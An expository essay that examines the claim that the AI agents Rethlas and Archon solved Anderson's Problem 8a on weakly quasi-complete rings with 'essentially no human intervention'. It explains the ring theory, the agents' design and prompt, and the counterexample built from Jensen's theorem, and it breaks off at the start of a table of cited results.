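# What "essentially no human intervention" meant in Peking University's AI solution of Anderson's problem

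## The claim, the problem and the two agents

On 4 April 2026, a team led by the Peking University mathematician Bin Dong posted a preprint about two AI agents, Rethlas and Archon. Dong's co-authors came from Peking University, IQuest Research and other institutions. Rethlas had answered an open question in commutative algebra, the branch of mathematics that studies number-like systems in which the order of multiplication does not matter. The question came from the algebraist D. D. Anderson and had been in print for about twelve years. Archon had then rewritten the answer in Lean 4, a programming language in which a computer checks every step of a proof. The team later replaced the preprint with a longer revision that cites papers from May 2026.

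The work came early in a busy year for AI and mathematics. Liu, a Stanford mathematician and co-author of the revised version, gives a timeline of the year in *Notes on Generative AI for Mathematical Research* (2026). According to Liu, Google DeepMind's agent Aletheia produced a paper in arithmetic geometry without human intervention in February. In November, Levent Alpöge of Anthropic announced a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, found with the company's AI model Claude and released as Lean code with a short explanatory note. Anderson's question is not on the timeline and is modest beside the later results. But Dong's team published the course of the search, the Lean code and an account of the runs, which together show much of what people did.

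### How the team worded the claim

In the abstract, the team reported resolving the problem and verifying the proof in Lean 4 "with essentially no human involvement". The introduction and conclusion use "essentially no human intervention" instead. For the two-agent framework as a general method for research problems, the team claimed only "minimal human intervention". The phrase "essentially no human intervention" appears in both the first and revised versions of the paper.

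These phrases differ in meaning, because to intervene is to step into something already under way. Someone who picks the problem, builds a search engine for theorems, writes the agent's instructions and then leaves the machine alone has been involved in the work but has not intervened in the run. Read strictly, the abstract therefore makes a bigger claim than the conclusion. The team probably meant the two words as synonyms, but a reader checking the claim has to decide which meaning to test.

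The grammar is also ambiguous. In the revised abstract, "with essentially no human involvement" comes at the end of a sentence about both solving the problem and verifying the solution, so it could apply to both or only to the verification. The matching sentence in the conclusion is ambiguous in the same way.

The revised conclusion also describes some of the human work that "essentially" allows for. It gives people a minimal role, "primarily verifying the semantic correctness of statements", which means confirming that the theorem in the Lean code is the one mathematicians had in mind. The team wrote that the formal side of the framework needs "only one or two individuals" who know mathematics and have almost no expertise in formalization, the work of rewriting a proof so that a computer can check it.

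In a companion paper, *On some open problems in commutative algebra resolved by Rethlas*, Jiang, Li and colleagues (2026) present eight problems that Rethlas settled, including Anderson's. They omit the "essentially", writing that Rethlas produced the proofs "with no human intervention" and that human experts verified them afterwards. The stronger wording is easier to defend here because it covers only the production of an informal proof, one in ordinary mathematical language, and not the Lean work or the experts' verification.

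### Rings, ideals and completions

A ring is a collection of things that can be added, subtracted and multiplied under the usual rules of arithmetic. The whole numbers form a ring, and so do the polynomials in one variable. Division is not always possible in a ring. For example, 3 divided by 2 is not a whole number. An ideal is a part of a ring where adding two members, or multiplying a member by anything in the ring, always gives a member of the ideal. The even numbers are an ideal of the whole numbers. Setting every member of an ideal equal to zero gives another ring, called a quotient.

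Anderson's question concerns Noetherian local rings. A ring is Noetherian if each of its ideals has a finite set of generators. It is local if it has exactly one maximal ideal, meaning an ideal that is smaller than the whole ring and has no other ideal between it and the whole ring. One example is the ring of fractions with odd denominators. Its maximal ideal M consists of the fractions with even numerators, and every other fraction in the ring has a reciprocal in the ring. M² consists of the fractions whose numerators are multiples of 4, M³ of those whose numerators are multiples of 8, and so on.

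The powers of M define a notion of distance in which two elements are close if their difference lies in a high power of M. In this ring, 1 is therefore closer to 33 than to 3. A sequence can then approach a limit that the ring does not contain. Take the numbers 1, −3, 5, −11 and 181. Their squares differ from −7 by 8, 16, 32, 128 and 32,768. These are all powers of 2, and one can continue the list so that ever higher powers of 2 divide the difference. The numbers approach a square root of −7, but no fraction is a square root of −7. The completion of a local ring is the larger ring that contains all such missing limits, much as the real numbers contain the limits that the rationals lack. A ring that already contains them is called complete.

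### Anderson's question

Completeness is a strong demand, and the two properties that Anderson compared ask for less. Cahen, Fontana and colleagues (2013), in *Open problems in commutative ring theory*, define both under Problem 8 of their list. Let R be a Noetherian local ring with maximal ideal M, and take any decreasing sequence of ideals A₁ ⊇ A₂ ⊇ A₃ ⊇ …, each inside the one before. Write ⋂Aₙ for the intersection, the elements that belong to every ideal in the sequence. The ring is *quasi-complete* if, for every such sequence and every natural number k, there is some s with

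Aₛ ⊆ (⋂Aₙ) + Mᵏ.

In words, the sequence comes as close as one likes to its own intersection. However thin a margin Mᵏ one sets, some ideal in the sequence fits inside the intersection plus that margin, and so does every ideal after it. The ring is *weakly quasi-complete* if this holds for the sequences that shrink to zero. For those the intersection drops out of the formula, and the condition reads

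Aₛ ⊆ Mᵏ whenever ⋂Aₙ = 0.

The fractions with odd denominators satisfy both conditions. Apart from zero and the whole ring, the only ideals are the powers of M. A decreasing sequence of ideals therefore either stops changing, and so reaches its intersection, or runs through higher and higher powers of M, and so eventually lies inside any given Mᵏ. The ring is therefore quasi-complete, but it is not complete, because it lacks a square root of −7. Cahen and colleagues make the same point about discrete valuation rings, the family to which this ring belongs.

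It helps to see a ring that fails. Take fractions of polynomials in X and Y, with rational coefficients and with denominators that are not zero at the origin. Here M consists of the fractions that vanish at the origin. Now consider the polynomials

Y − X, then Y − X − X²/2, then Y − X − X²/2 − X³/6, and so on,

which cut off the infinite series for Y − (eˣ − 1) at later and later points. Let Aₙ contain every element of the ring that agrees with some multiple of the full series except in terms of degree n or higher. These ideals shrink to zero, because eˣ satisfies no polynomial equation and so no element of the ring except zero is a multiple of the full series. Yet each Aₙ contains one of the polynomials above, with its bare Y, and nothing in M² has a term of degree one. The sequence shrinks to zero without ever fitting inside M². This ring is not even weakly quasi-complete.

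Quasi-completeness implies weak quasi-completeness, since the weak condition covers only some of the sequences. The converse was open, and it is Problem 8a: "Is a weakly quasi-complete ring quasi-complete?" Anderson had already shown that a ring is quasi-complete exactly when every one of its quotients is weakly quasi-complete. The condition on quotients is sufficient because, if a sequence of ideals has intersection I, its image in the quotient by I has intersection zero, and the weak condition applies there. The question is therefore whether a weakly quasi-complete ring can have a quotient that is not weakly quasi-complete.

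Anderson had also shown that the two properties coincide for one-dimensional domains, so any domain that has only one of them must have dimension at least two. A domain is a ring in which two nonzero elements never multiply to zero, and its dimension is the number of steps in its longest chain of prime ideals. The ring of fractions with odd denominators, for example, has dimension one.

The answer to Problem 8a is no. Rethlas constructed a counterexample, a weakly quasi-complete ring that is not quasi-complete because it has a quotient that is not weakly quasi-complete.

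"Proved Anderson's conjecture" is therefore a loose description. Problem 8a was a question, and the answer was no. The conjecture Anderson published in this area was about Problem 8b: polynomial rings like the failing example above, in two or more variables over any field, are not weakly quasi-complete. Anderson proved this for countable fields. Farley proved it for all fields in *Quasi-Completeness and Localizations of Polynomial Domains*, a three-page paper that appeared in 2016, ten years before Rethlas.

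Some of the looseness began with the team. The revised version uses "Anderson's open problem" in its headings but "Anderson's conjecture" in its account of the Lean work, and the public code is named "Anderson-Conjecture". Jiang and colleagues write in their introduction that Anderson asked whether the properties coincide, then label Problem 8a "Anderson's conjecture" and restate it as an instruction to prove that a counterexample exists. A solver given that instruction doesn't have to find out which way the answer goes, as it would with a question.

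### Agents, Lean 4 and the pipeline

Liu defines an agent as a model plus a harness. The model is a large language model, a program trained on a great deal of text to continue whatever text it receives. The harness is the software around the model that determines what goes into its limited working memory, which tools it can use, and when it should try again. With a harness, a model can work for hours or days, search the literature, and keep notes in files and return to them.

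Liu describes Rethlas's relatively simple design as "a generator and a verifier in a loop" and compares it to one mathematician and a referee. The generator writes a proof and the verifier looks for mistakes. But both are language models working in English, and a language model can accept a bad proof for the same sorts of reasons it can write one.

Lean removes most of that worry. In Lean, definitions, statements and proofs are all code, and a small program called the kernel checks that each step follows from the ones before. Published proofs leave out steps that readers can fill in themselves, but a Lean proof can't skip any. Liu gives the example of the Liquid Tensor Experiment, in which the mathematician Peter Scholze challenged others to formalize a difficult theorem he had proved with Dustin Clausen. Formalizing it took a team led by Johan Commelin.

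Formalizers build on Mathlib, a shared library of mathematics written in Lean that covers much of an undergraduate degree and a substantial amount of graduate-level material. When a proof needs a theory that Mathlib lacks, the formalizer has to build that theory or find a way around it. Whatever the library contains, the kernel checks only that a proof establishes the formal statement. Somebody has to read the definitions to decide whether that statement is the one intended.

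The team's pipeline runs the two agents in sequence. Rethlas starts from a statement of the problem, searches for useful results with Matlas, the team's search engine for mathematical statements, and tries different approaches until its verifier accepts an informal proof. Archon turns that proof into a Lean project with the unproved steps marked, then fills in those steps, using LeanSearch, the team's theorem search engine, to find what is already in the Mathlib library. If Archon gets stuck on the mathematics, it can query another language model for an argument or call Rethlas again. The process ends when the whole project compiles with no steps missing, which took about 80 hours of running time for Anderson's problem.

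People can shape the result of such a pipeline even if they leave it alone while it runs. People built the search engines, picked this problem from a long list, and read the final theorem to check that it was the right statement. Whether "essentially no human intervention" is a fair description depends on what people set up, chose, and checked at every stage.

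## What people chose and built before the search began

### Picking the problem

A person has to give Rethlas an open problem to work on, and this one came from a published list. The list, by Cahen and colleagues, appeared in print in 2014 as a 23-page chapter in a volume on commutative algebra. Its problems are numbered up to at least 37, and several have more than one part, so the team had dozens of questions to choose from.

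Ju, Gao and colleagues (2026) announced the result in the preprint *Automated Conjecture Resolution with Formal Verification*. They give no reason for choosing Problem 8a over the others, though they explain their other choices. To test Archon, they took two of the ten problems in the First Proof benchmark, because Mathlib already covered much of the background and the difficulty lay in the proofs rather than in discovering the right construction. The mathematician Brian Conrad brought them a question about algebraic groups, and Jiahong Yu suggested one in p-adic Hodge theory. Problem 8a may have appealed to the team because its statement fits in a paragraph, a single example would settle it if the answer were no, and Anderson had already proved useful facts about it, but this is a guess.

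It is also unknown how many other problems Rethlas tried. The best evidence is the May 2026 paper by Jiang and colleagues, which covers eight problems. Six come from the 2014 list and two from Erman and Sam's survey of Boij–Söderberg theory, which studies what tables of numbers can arise from certain algebraic objects. The answer was no for six of the eight problems and yes for two. The eight problems represent slightly fewer separate results, because the same counterexample settles both Problems 4a(i) and 4a(ii), which concern whether two related finiteness conditions carry over from a ring to a larger ring built from it.

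Jiang and colleagues report only resolved problems, and their introduction does not give the number of problems Rethlas attempted or the number of runs each success took. The team's public GitHub repository, frenzymath's *Rethlas Results*, sorts raw outputs by field and problem list and presents them as results, so it does not provide these counts either.

This gap is common in AI mathematics. Epoch AI, a research group that measures AI capabilities, describes it for the Erdős problems, a large collection of questions posed by Paul Erdős. Outsiders don't know how many people have tried AI on these problems, which ones they tried or how much computing they used, and AI companies have disclosed little about the experiments behind their most impressive results. Epoch AI responded by creating a benchmark of 68 of the problems, with public code and a default budget of $300 per problem.

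Some projects publish how many problems they attempted. Liu records that Google DeepMind's Aletheia autonomously solved four open Erdős problems in a study of 700, and that the 722 manuscripts OpenAI released in October 2026 came from about 4,000 attempted problems. Liu also reports that Rethlas failed on a later combinatorics problem, where three runs produced draft proofs but its verifier accepted none of them.

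Without a similar figure for the 2014 list, nobody outside the team can say how often Rethlas succeeds on problems of this kind. Whether people intervened is a separate question, and the answer depends partly on how Problem 8a was chosen. The team may have run Rethlas on the whole list and written up the results, in which case the choice involved no mathematical judgment. Or someone who knew the field may have read the list and judged that this problem could be solved. Neither would count as intervening in the run itself, but the second would be a substantial human contribution. Mathematicians value the ability to tell which open problems are ready to be solved, and doctoral students often depend on an adviser for it.

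### What the prompt contained

The text Rethlas received has to be inferred from its output. Rethlas writes its proof as a file of lemmas, and according to Liu the file ends with the main theorem in its original wording. Ju and colleagues print the file for Anderson's problem as Appendix B in the first version of their paper and Appendix C in the revised one. The "theorem" at the end is a long paragraph that reads like an entry in a problem list. It includes two references still numbered 24 and 4, which make sense only in a longer bibliography. Somebody almost certainly copied the passage from the 2014 list.

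The paragraph starts by defining the two properties and giving some basic facts about how they relate to completeness. It also gives two facts that are more useful to a solver. The first is Anderson's theorem, which links a ring's quasi-completeness to the weak quasi-completeness of its quotients. The second is a test for one-dimensional Noetherian local domains. For these rings the two properties coincide, and they hold exactly when the ring is *analytically irreducible*, meaning its completion is still a domain.

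A domain can lose that status when one adds the missing limits. Take fractions of polynomials in x and y, with denominators that are not zero at the origin, and impose the rule y² = x²(1 + x). This rule describes a curve that crosses itself at the origin. The ring is a domain. In its completion, however, 1 + x has a square root, the infinite series

r = 1 + x/2 − x²/8 + …

and therefore

(y − xr)(y + xr) = y² − x²(1 + x) = 0,

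although neither factor is zero. The completion is not a domain, and by the test in the prompt the original ring is not weakly quasi-complete.

With Anderson's theorem and this test, a solver can reduce the problem to the more concrete task of finding a weakly quasi-complete ring with a one-dimensional quotient that breaks up in this way. Rethlas did exactly this in its proof, citing both facts to "the problem statement itself". The prompt did not contain a way to recognise that the larger ring is weakly quasi-complete, or a theorem guaranteeing that a suitable ring exists. Rethlas took both from the literature.

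Ju and colleagues give the agent, Rethlas, a little too much credit for recasting the problem as a search for a weakly quasi-complete ring with a bad quotient. They say an opening literature search led it to this step, but the theorem that justifies the step was already in the prompt. Including the theorem was hardly secret help, since a mathematician who took the problem from the list would have had the same facts.

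The last sentence of the prompt is harder to excuse. Problem 8a is a question, but the prompt ends with the instruction "Prove that there exists a weakly quasi-complete ring that is not quasi-complete." Jiang and colleagues use the same sentence in their restatement, although the other seven problems in their paper all end in a question. Yet in both versions of the preprint, Ju and colleagues write that they tasked Rethlas with "exploring both possibilities", that the implication always holds or that a counterexample exists.

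The two statements would be consistent if the team ran Rethlas twice, once with an instruction to prove the implication and once with an instruction to refute it, and the appendix shows the output of the run that succeeded. This is an inference, as Ju and colleagues do not mention a second run. Liu writes that Rethlas received only the problem statement in three other cases, and quotes a prompt for one of them that begins "prove or disprove", but does not describe the prompt for Anderson's question.

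Other explanations are possible, and some are worse for the claim of autonomy. The team might have started with the open question, seen Rethlas's output point towards a counterexample, and then rewritten the prompt, which would plainly be an intervention. Or somebody might have guessed from the start that the answer was a counterexample, in which case the phrase about both possibilities is just loose writing.

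The published account of the search suggests that this run had a fixed direction. The three plans Rethlas first drew up were all for building a counterexample to the implication. On the algebraic-groups question, by contrast, the team asked for "a proof or a counterexample", and Rethlas turned to a proof after failing to find a counterexample.

How much the team helped by giving a direction depends on how they chose it. Not knowing which side to argue is a large part of the difficulty for a person working on an open problem, and months spent on the wrong side may yield nothing. If someone on the team chose the side by judgement, that person removed a real obstacle. But the team could also have tried both directions by paying for a second run. A wrong instruction would have done no harm as long as the verifier worked, since a false statement has no correct proof. If the team did try both,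 choosing the direction took computing time but no insight, and the search time in the revised version, about 45 minutes, may leave out the run that failed.

### How the team built Rethlas

For Anderson's problem, Ju and colleagues ran Rethlas on OpenAI's GPT-5.4, at a high reasoning setting, rather than on a language model they had trained themselves. They ran the model through Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, which lets a model run commands and read and write files. The team built the structure around the model: instructions, a memory, a search engine and a division of labour between two agents.

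The generator and the verifier both use GPT-5.4, but they have different instructions and receive different information. As Liu describes the design, the generator keeps its context between rounds, so half-finished ideas and dead ends stay available. A verifier with a fresh context checks each draft. It receives the proof and its references, but not the reasoning behind them. It then reports critical errors, gaps and hints for repair, and the loop stops only when it reports no critical errors or gaps.

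The team instructed the verifier to go through the statements in order and examine steps that the proof skips or passes over without enough justification. If the proof never uses one of the assumptions, the verifier has to decide whether the assumption is redundant or the proof is missing something. It also has to look up each theorem that the proof cites, confirm that the theorem exists and applies, and check that its terms mean the same thing in the proof and in the cited source, since mathematicians in different areas often use one word for different things.

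The generator works from seven *skills*, which are written instructions based on the habits of research mathematicians. When its reasoning stalls, the agent uses *construct toy examples*. It builds a simple case in which both the assumptions and the conclusion hold, and looks for a pattern in it. When a claim looks shaky, the agent uses *construct counterexamples* to look for a case in which the assumptions hold but the conclusion fails. It uses a third skill, *search relevant results*, to search the literature. It must check that any theorem it finds applies to the problem, and it must also read the proof, because the technique may be useful even if the theorem is not.

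The remaining skills organise the attempt at a proof. With *propose subgoal decomposition plans*, the agent breaks the problem into smaller claims. In *direct proving*, it tries to prove the claims in each plan and notes where it gets stuck. If no plan succeeds, the agent turns to *recursive proving*, in which several subagents work in parallel. Each subagent gets one plan and a note of the difficulties found in all the plans, and may revise its plan but not simply discard it. If these attempts also fail, the agent uses *identify key failures* to look for what they have in common, such as a recurring obstruction or missing background, and the next round of plans builds on what it finds.

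The team set no fixed order for the skills. The agent assesses its progress and picks one. By November 2026 the design had grown to ten skills, according to Liu, including separate ones for consulting the memory and for drawing immediate conclusions. Liu also describes a rule that blocks literature search in every odd-numbered round, to make the agent think for itself before it reads. Ju and colleagues do not mention this rule, so it may not have applied to Anderson's problem.

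The agent records examples, counterexamples and plans in a working memory that it can search later. Liu describes separate files for each type of note, including one for failed paths and one for the verifier's reports, which the agent can add to but not erase. This makes the agent less likely to repeat a failed approach during a long search.

Matlas, the search engine, probably took the most work to build. The version in these experiments held about 13.6 million mathematical statements from papers on the preprint server arXiv, among them definitions, theorems, corollaries, examples and remarks. A program converts each statement into a vector, a long list of numbers, in such a way that statements with similar meanings get vectors that point in similar directions. When Rethlas submits a query, Matlas converts it into a vector q in the same way and compares it with the vector s of each stored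 statement by the cosine of the angle between them:

cos θ = (q · s) / (|q| |s|).

The closer this number is to 1, the better the match. Matlas returns the statements that match best, even if they share few words with the query, so a user can describe a theorem that ought to exist and see whether anyone has proved something like it.

Ju and colleagues instructed Rethlas to query Matlas first, then use general web search for background or to follow up what Matlas found. They note in the revised version of their paper that this Matlas was a preliminary internal system, with statements taken directly from papers without further processing. Anyone repeating the search with the public version would be using a different collection of statements, which has 8.51 million from 435,000 published papers and more than 1,900 textbooks, with definitions filled in so that each statement makes more sense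 on its own.

### Whether building the tool counts as intervening

The case for not counting any of this as intervention is that Rethlas is a general tool. None of its seven skills mentions rings or completions, and the same basic design has produced results on algebraic groups, in p-adic Hodge theory, in analysis and in combinatorics. A librarian who catalogues mathematics journals does not intervene in every theorem readers prove with their help. Also, people build every machine, so if building one counted as intervening in its results, the phrase "essentially no human intervention" would be useless for telling one result from another.

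Liu, who has worked on several of these agents, thinks the people who build the tools add far less to human understanding of an AI-assisted proof than those who use the tools to solve the problem, and that those who explain the solution add the most. This ranking covers contributions to understanding, so it does not show who produced the proof. It is also hard to apply to Anderson's problem, because the same team built and used the tool, and as far as anyone has reported, using it to find the proof meant picking a problem and writing a prompt.

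The team put a good deal of human research practice into Rethlas. Its skills are written versions of mathematicians' habits. The instruction to start with the search engine Matlas directed the agent to the literature, which already contained a theorem the proof depends on. Ju and colleagues attribute the informal agent's success largely to Matlas, although they report no run on this problem without it. By that account, much of the success came from something people designed, so it is odd that they leave Matlas's makers out when describing what people did.

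That is a good argument that people contributed a great deal, but it doesn't show that they intervened, because the design was not a response to anything that happened on this problem. If the team had tried early versions of Rethlas on Problem 8a and adjusted the skills or the search engine until one succeeded, their knowledge of the earlier failures would have shaped the final run, even though nobody touched it. Ju and colleagues report that they tested Archon on the First Proof problems before they turned to Anderson's, but they do not say which problems they used while developing Rethlas. A copy of the code from before the first attempt on Problem 8a would help a lot in determining whether attempts on that problem influenced the design.

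The system's design is fairly good evidence that people didn't tune it for Anderson's problem. Instructions as broad as "look for a counterexample when a claim seems fragile" leave little room for hints about one question in ring theory, and a search engine filled with millions of unprocessed statements doesn't look adjusted for a single problem. The prompt is the only input the team has described that people prepared specifically for Anderson's question, and it specified which answer Rethlas should prove.

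## How Rethlas found the counterexample

### From the prompt to a plan

According to the revised version, the run took about 45 minutes. Ju and colleagues do not mention anyone giving Rethlas a hint or correction between the prompt and the accepted proof. They include the finished proof file but no session log, so readers can check the proof but have to rely on their summary of how the search went.

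Rethlas began with a broad search, using the problem text and its references as queries. It found the 2014 problem list and the short paper in which Farley settled Problem 8b, the companion question about polynomial rings. After this search, Rethlas set out to find a weakly quasi-complete ring with a quotient that is not weakly quasi-complete, a goal that Anderson's theorem in the prompt already implied.

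Rethlas then searched more narrowly. One query to Matlas was phrased as a theorem: "There exists a weakly quasi-complete local ring with a quotient isomorphic to" S. The ring S, the earlier example of a ring that is not weakly quasi-complete, consists of the fractions of polynomials in X and Y, with coefficients from any field. A theorem matching the query would have settled Anderson's question. Matlas returned a less direct result, a 2019 paper by Susan Loepp and five co-authors on how a Noetherian local ring relates to its completion. Rethlas noted that this line of research might help to build a counterexample, and drafted three plans.

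Plan A was to enlarge a ring that fails the weak condition, ideally S, into a weakly quasi-complete ring R that has S as a quotient. The added elements would all multiply with one another to zero. For this to work, every bad sequence of ideals in S, one that shrinks to zero without fitting inside a high power of the maximal ideal, has to stop being bad in R. Ju and colleagues report only that the plan made no clear progress, but a simple case shows the difficulty. Suppose the added elements form a copy of S, so that R consists of pairs with the multiplication rule

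(s, t)(s′, t′) = (ss′, st′ + s′t).

If Aₙ is a bad sequence in S, then for each n the pairs with both entries in Aₙ form an ideal of R. These ideals also shrink to zero, and none of them fits inside a high power of R's maximal ideal, so they form a bad sequence in the enlarged ring R.

Plan C was to place S inside a weakly quasi-complete ring U with maximal ideal N, and then study S + N or a related way of gluing the two rings together. This plan also failed, again without a published explanation. One obstacle is that Anderson's question is about Noetherian rings. Setting N equal to zero in S + N gives back S only if S and N have only zero in common. Every nonzero element s of S then has a reciprocal in U, so for any nonzero m in N, the elements m/s, m/s², m/s³ and so on are all in N. The multiples of each of these elements form an ideal of S + N. If s has no reciprocal in S, each ideal is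 larger than the one before, and such an endless chain cannot exist in a Noetherian ring.

Plan B was to build a weakly quasi-complete domain by controlling its "formal fibres", then pick a non-prime ideal for which the completion of the quotient has an obvious defect. The draft didn't include a method for building the ring or a rule for picking the ideal.

While working on these plans, Rethlas kept reading about rings and their completions, and found the theorem it needed in Jensen's *Completions of UFDs with Semi-Local Formal Fibers* (2006). It then chose a specific complete ring T and wrote Plan D, a more precise version of Plan B in which Jensen's theorem supplies the ring and a prime ideal of T determines which quotient to take. The generator filled in the details and wrote up the proof, which the verifier accepted.

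### How Rethlas could have reached Jensen's paper

Ju and colleagues credit Matlas with finding Jensen's theorem. This is puzzling because the version of Matlas used in the run held statements from arXiv papers, while the raw output lists Jensen's paper under a journal identifier with "arXiv id: none". They do not explain the discrepancy.

Rethlas most likely found Jensen's theorem by searching the web. Its instructions allowed it to follow up references from Matlas's results that way. It had already found a paper by Loepp through Matlas, and Jensen's proof follows a construction that Loepp published in 1997. Jensen's text is also freely available on a University of Kentucky website. Alternatively, Matlas may have contained a restatement of the theorem from a later arXiv paper. A third possibility is that GPT-5.4 reproduced the theorem from its training data, but Rethlas quotes it almost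 word for word and with the right number, so it was more likely copying from the text.

If the web search found the paper, Matlas pointed Rethlas to the right area but did not find the theorem itself. This matters more for judging Matlas as a search engine than for the claim of autonomy, since none of these routes requires a person to have given Rethlas the paper.

### Unique factorization and the generic formal fibre

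The proof also uses the terms *prime* and *height one*. An ideal smaller than the whole ring is *prime* if, whenever it contains a product, it contains at least one of the factors. In the whole numbers, the multiples of 3 form a prime ideal, but the multiples of 6 do not, because 2 × 3 is a multiple of 6 and neither 2 nor 3 is. The quotient of a ring by an ideal is a domain exactly when the ideal is prime. In a domain, a nonzero prime ideal has *height one* if the only prime ideal strictly inside it is the zero ideal.

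A *prime element* is a nonzero element whose multiples form a prime ideal. A *unique factorization domain*, or UFD, is a domain in which every nonzero element without a reciprocal is a product of prime elements. The factorization is then unique, apart from the order of the factors and multiplication by elements with reciprocals. The whole numbers are the standard example.

The proof uses one consequence of this definition. In a UFD, every prime ideal of height one is *principal*, meaning that it consists of the multiples of a single element. Any nonzero element of such an ideal factors into primes, and since the ideal is prime, it contains one of these factors, p. The multiples of p then form a nonzero prime ideal inside an ideal of height one, so the two ideals are equal.

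The other idea is the *generic formal fibre* of a Noetherian local domain A. If T is the completion of A, this is the set of prime ideals P of T for which P ∩ A = 0, meaning that P contains no nonzero element of A. It is trivial if the zero ideal is its only member.

For the ring S in the Matlas query, the fibre is not trivial. For example, with rational coefficients, the multiples of the series Y − (eˣ − 1) form a nonzero prime ideal of the completion, and the only multiple in S is zero.

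A criterion in Farley's paper connects this idea to Anderson's question. A Noetherian local domain is weakly quasi-complete exactly when every nonzero prime ideal of its completion contains a nonzero element of the ring. In other words, the ring's generic formal fibre is trivial.

To see where the criterion comes from, suppose first that some nonzero prime P of T contains no nonzero element of A. The argument for S then works with P in place of the multiples of the series. Let Aₙ be the set of elements of A that differ from an element of P by an element of the nth power of T's maximal ideal. The intersection of these ideals is P ∩ A, which is zero. But each ideal contains a close approximation to the same nonzero element of P, so no sufficiently high power of A's maximal ideal contains any of them.

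For the converse, suppose a sequence Aₙ shrinks to zero in A, but no Aₙ fits inside a certain power of the maximal ideal. A limiting argument then gives a nonzero element c of T that lies in the ideal of T generated by Aₙ for every n. Any multiple of c that lies in A also lies in every Aₙ, so it is zero. The multiples of c therefore form a nonzero ideal of T that meets A only in zero, and a standard argument enlarges it to a prime ideal with the same property.

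The task is now to find a UFD with a trivial generic formal fibre whose completion T is not a UFD. The trivial fibre makes the ring weakly quasi-complete, and because T is not a UFD, the ring has a quotient that is not weakly quasi-complete.

### The complete ring T

Rethlas chose

T = ℂx, y, z/(x² − yz),

the power series in x, y and z with complex coefficients, subject to the rule x² = yz. One can picture it by setting

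x = uv, y = u², z = v².

The rule then holds automatically, and T becomes the ring of power series in u and v whose terms all have even total degree, such as 3 + uv − u³v.

Rethlas stated that the two descriptions of T agree but did not prove that no nonzero element of T vanishes under this substitution. The missing argument is short. Replacing x² with yz puts every element of T in the form f(y, z) + x·g(y, z). After the substitution, f contains only even powers of u and x·g contains only odd powers, so they cannot cancel, and the sum is zero only if f and g are both zero.

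This picture shows that T is a domain, since nonzero power series in u and v never multiply to zero. T is not a UFD, because x·x = y·z gives two different factorizations of the same element. None of x, y and z factors further, because each has degree two in u and v, and any element of T without a reciprocal has only terms of degree two or higher.

Let Q be the ideal generated by x and y. In terms of u and v, it consists of the members of T that are divisible by u. It is prime because u divides a product of power series only if it divides one of the factors. It has height one because T has dimension two and setting x and y to zero leaves the ring of power series in z, which has dimension one.

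Q is not principal. If it consisted of the multiples of one element g, then uv and u² would both be multiples of g. Both have degree two and g has no terms of lower degree, so the degree-two part of g would be a constant times uv and also a constant times u², which is impossible. Rethlas reached the same conclusion with a standard count showing that Q needs at least two generators.

Geometrically, the equation x² = yz describes a cone, and Q corresponds to a straight line on it. The plane y = 0 touches the cone along that line, so the equation y = 0 gives the line counted twice, and no single equation gives it counted exactly once.

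### Jensen's theorem supplies the ring A

The completion of a unique factorization domain (UFD) need not be a UFD. In *Characterization of completions of unique factorization domains* (1993), Heitmann determined exactly which complete local rings are completions of UFDs. They are fields, discrete valuation rings, and rings of depth at least two in which no nonzero whole-number multiple of 1 is a zero divisor. *Depth* is the length of the longest list of elements of the maximal ideal in which each is not a zero divisor once the earlier ones are set to zero. The list y, z meets this condition in T, so T has depth two.

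Heitmann's theorem gives a UFD with completion T but does not control its generic formal fibre. Jensen's Corollary 2.4 does. It applies to a complete local ring T that has as many elements as its quotient by its maximal ideal. Given a prime ideal P of T, the corollary says exactly when there is a local UFD A with completion T whose generic formal fibre consists of the primes inside P. If T is a field or a discrete valuation ring, P has to be zero. Otherwise T needs depth at least two, and three further conditions must hold:

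- P is not the maximal ideal, and it contains every "associated" prime of T, a finite set of primes that between them contain all the zero divisors.
- P contains no nonzero whole-number multiple of 1.
- P contains every prime ideal J at which T has depth one but J has height greater than one.

Rethlas took P to be the zero ideal, which makes the fibre trivial. Since T is a domain, its only associated prime is zero, so the first condition holds, and the second is immediate. Jensen describes the last condition as "by far the most difficult to check", but adds that it holds automatically for rings that satisfy Serre's condition (S2). T satisfies (S2) because it is Cohen–Macaulay, meaning that depth and height agree at every prime ideal, so no prime J can violate the last condition.

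The requirement on the number of elements also holds, but Rethlas gave no argument for it. The quotient of T by its maximal ideal is the field of complex numbers, which has 2^ℵ₀ elements. A power series is a countable list of complex coefficients, and the number of such lists is

(2^ℵ₀)^ℵ₀ = 2^ℵ₀.

T therefore has exactly as many elements as the complex numbers.

Rethlas's verifier had instructions to examine skipped steps, but it accepted the proof with this gap and the one about the substitution. Ju and colleagues say a human mathematician would consider such details negligible. That is fair for a written proof, though Archon later had to supply both arguments in Lean.

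Jensen's result was close to the weakest that would have worked in the proof. According to Jensen, Loepp constructed UFDs with prescribed fibres in 1997 for complete domains that satisfy (S2), a class that includes T. But Loepp's theorem, as Jensen quotes it, prescribes the fibre by a list of *nonzero* prime ideals. Rethlas needed a list containing only the zero ideal, which Jensen's version allows.

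To build A, Jensen starts from a small subring of T and enlarges it step by step. For a nonzero prime ideal of T, one step adds an element t of that ideal, so that the growing ring contains a nonzero element of it. Jensen picks t to satisfy no polynomial equation over the ring built so far, even modulo certain prime ideals, which preserves unique factorization. Other steps ensure that the completion of the final ring is T. The construction generally takes uncountably many steps and involves choices along the way, so it gives no formula for A. Ju and colleagues acknowledge in the revised version that their example is non-constructive and depends heavily on the axiom of choice.

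### Why A is a counterexample

A is weakly quasi-complete by Farley's criterion, since its generic formal fibre is trivial.

The other half of the proof uses the line on the cone to find a bad quotient. Let q = Q ∩ A. Because Q is not zero and the fibre is trivial, q is not zero. By a general property of completions, the height of q is at most the height of Q, so q has height one. Since A is a UFD, q consists of the multiples of a prime element a of A.

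In the larger ring T, the multiples of a form an ideal aT contained in Q. If aT were prime, it would equal Q, because aT is nonzero and Q has height one. But Q is not principal, so aT is not prime, even though a is a prime element of A.

So A/aA is a domain and T/aT is not. T/aT is the completion of A/aA, because completing a Noetherian local ring and then taking a quotient gives the same result as taking the quotient first. A/aA has dimension one, since A has dimension two and setting a prime element equal to zero lowers the dimension by one.

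So A/aA is a one-dimensional domain whose completion is not a domain, like the ring of a curve that crosses itself. By Anderson's test for one-dimensional domains, A/aA is not weakly quasi-complete. By Anderson's theorem about quotients, every quotient of a quasi-complete ring is weakly quasi-complete, so A is not quasi-complete, which answers Problem 8a.

### What the prompt supplied and what Rethlas found

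The proof cites four published results.

| Result | Source | How Rethlas got it | Role in the proof |
|---|---|---|---|
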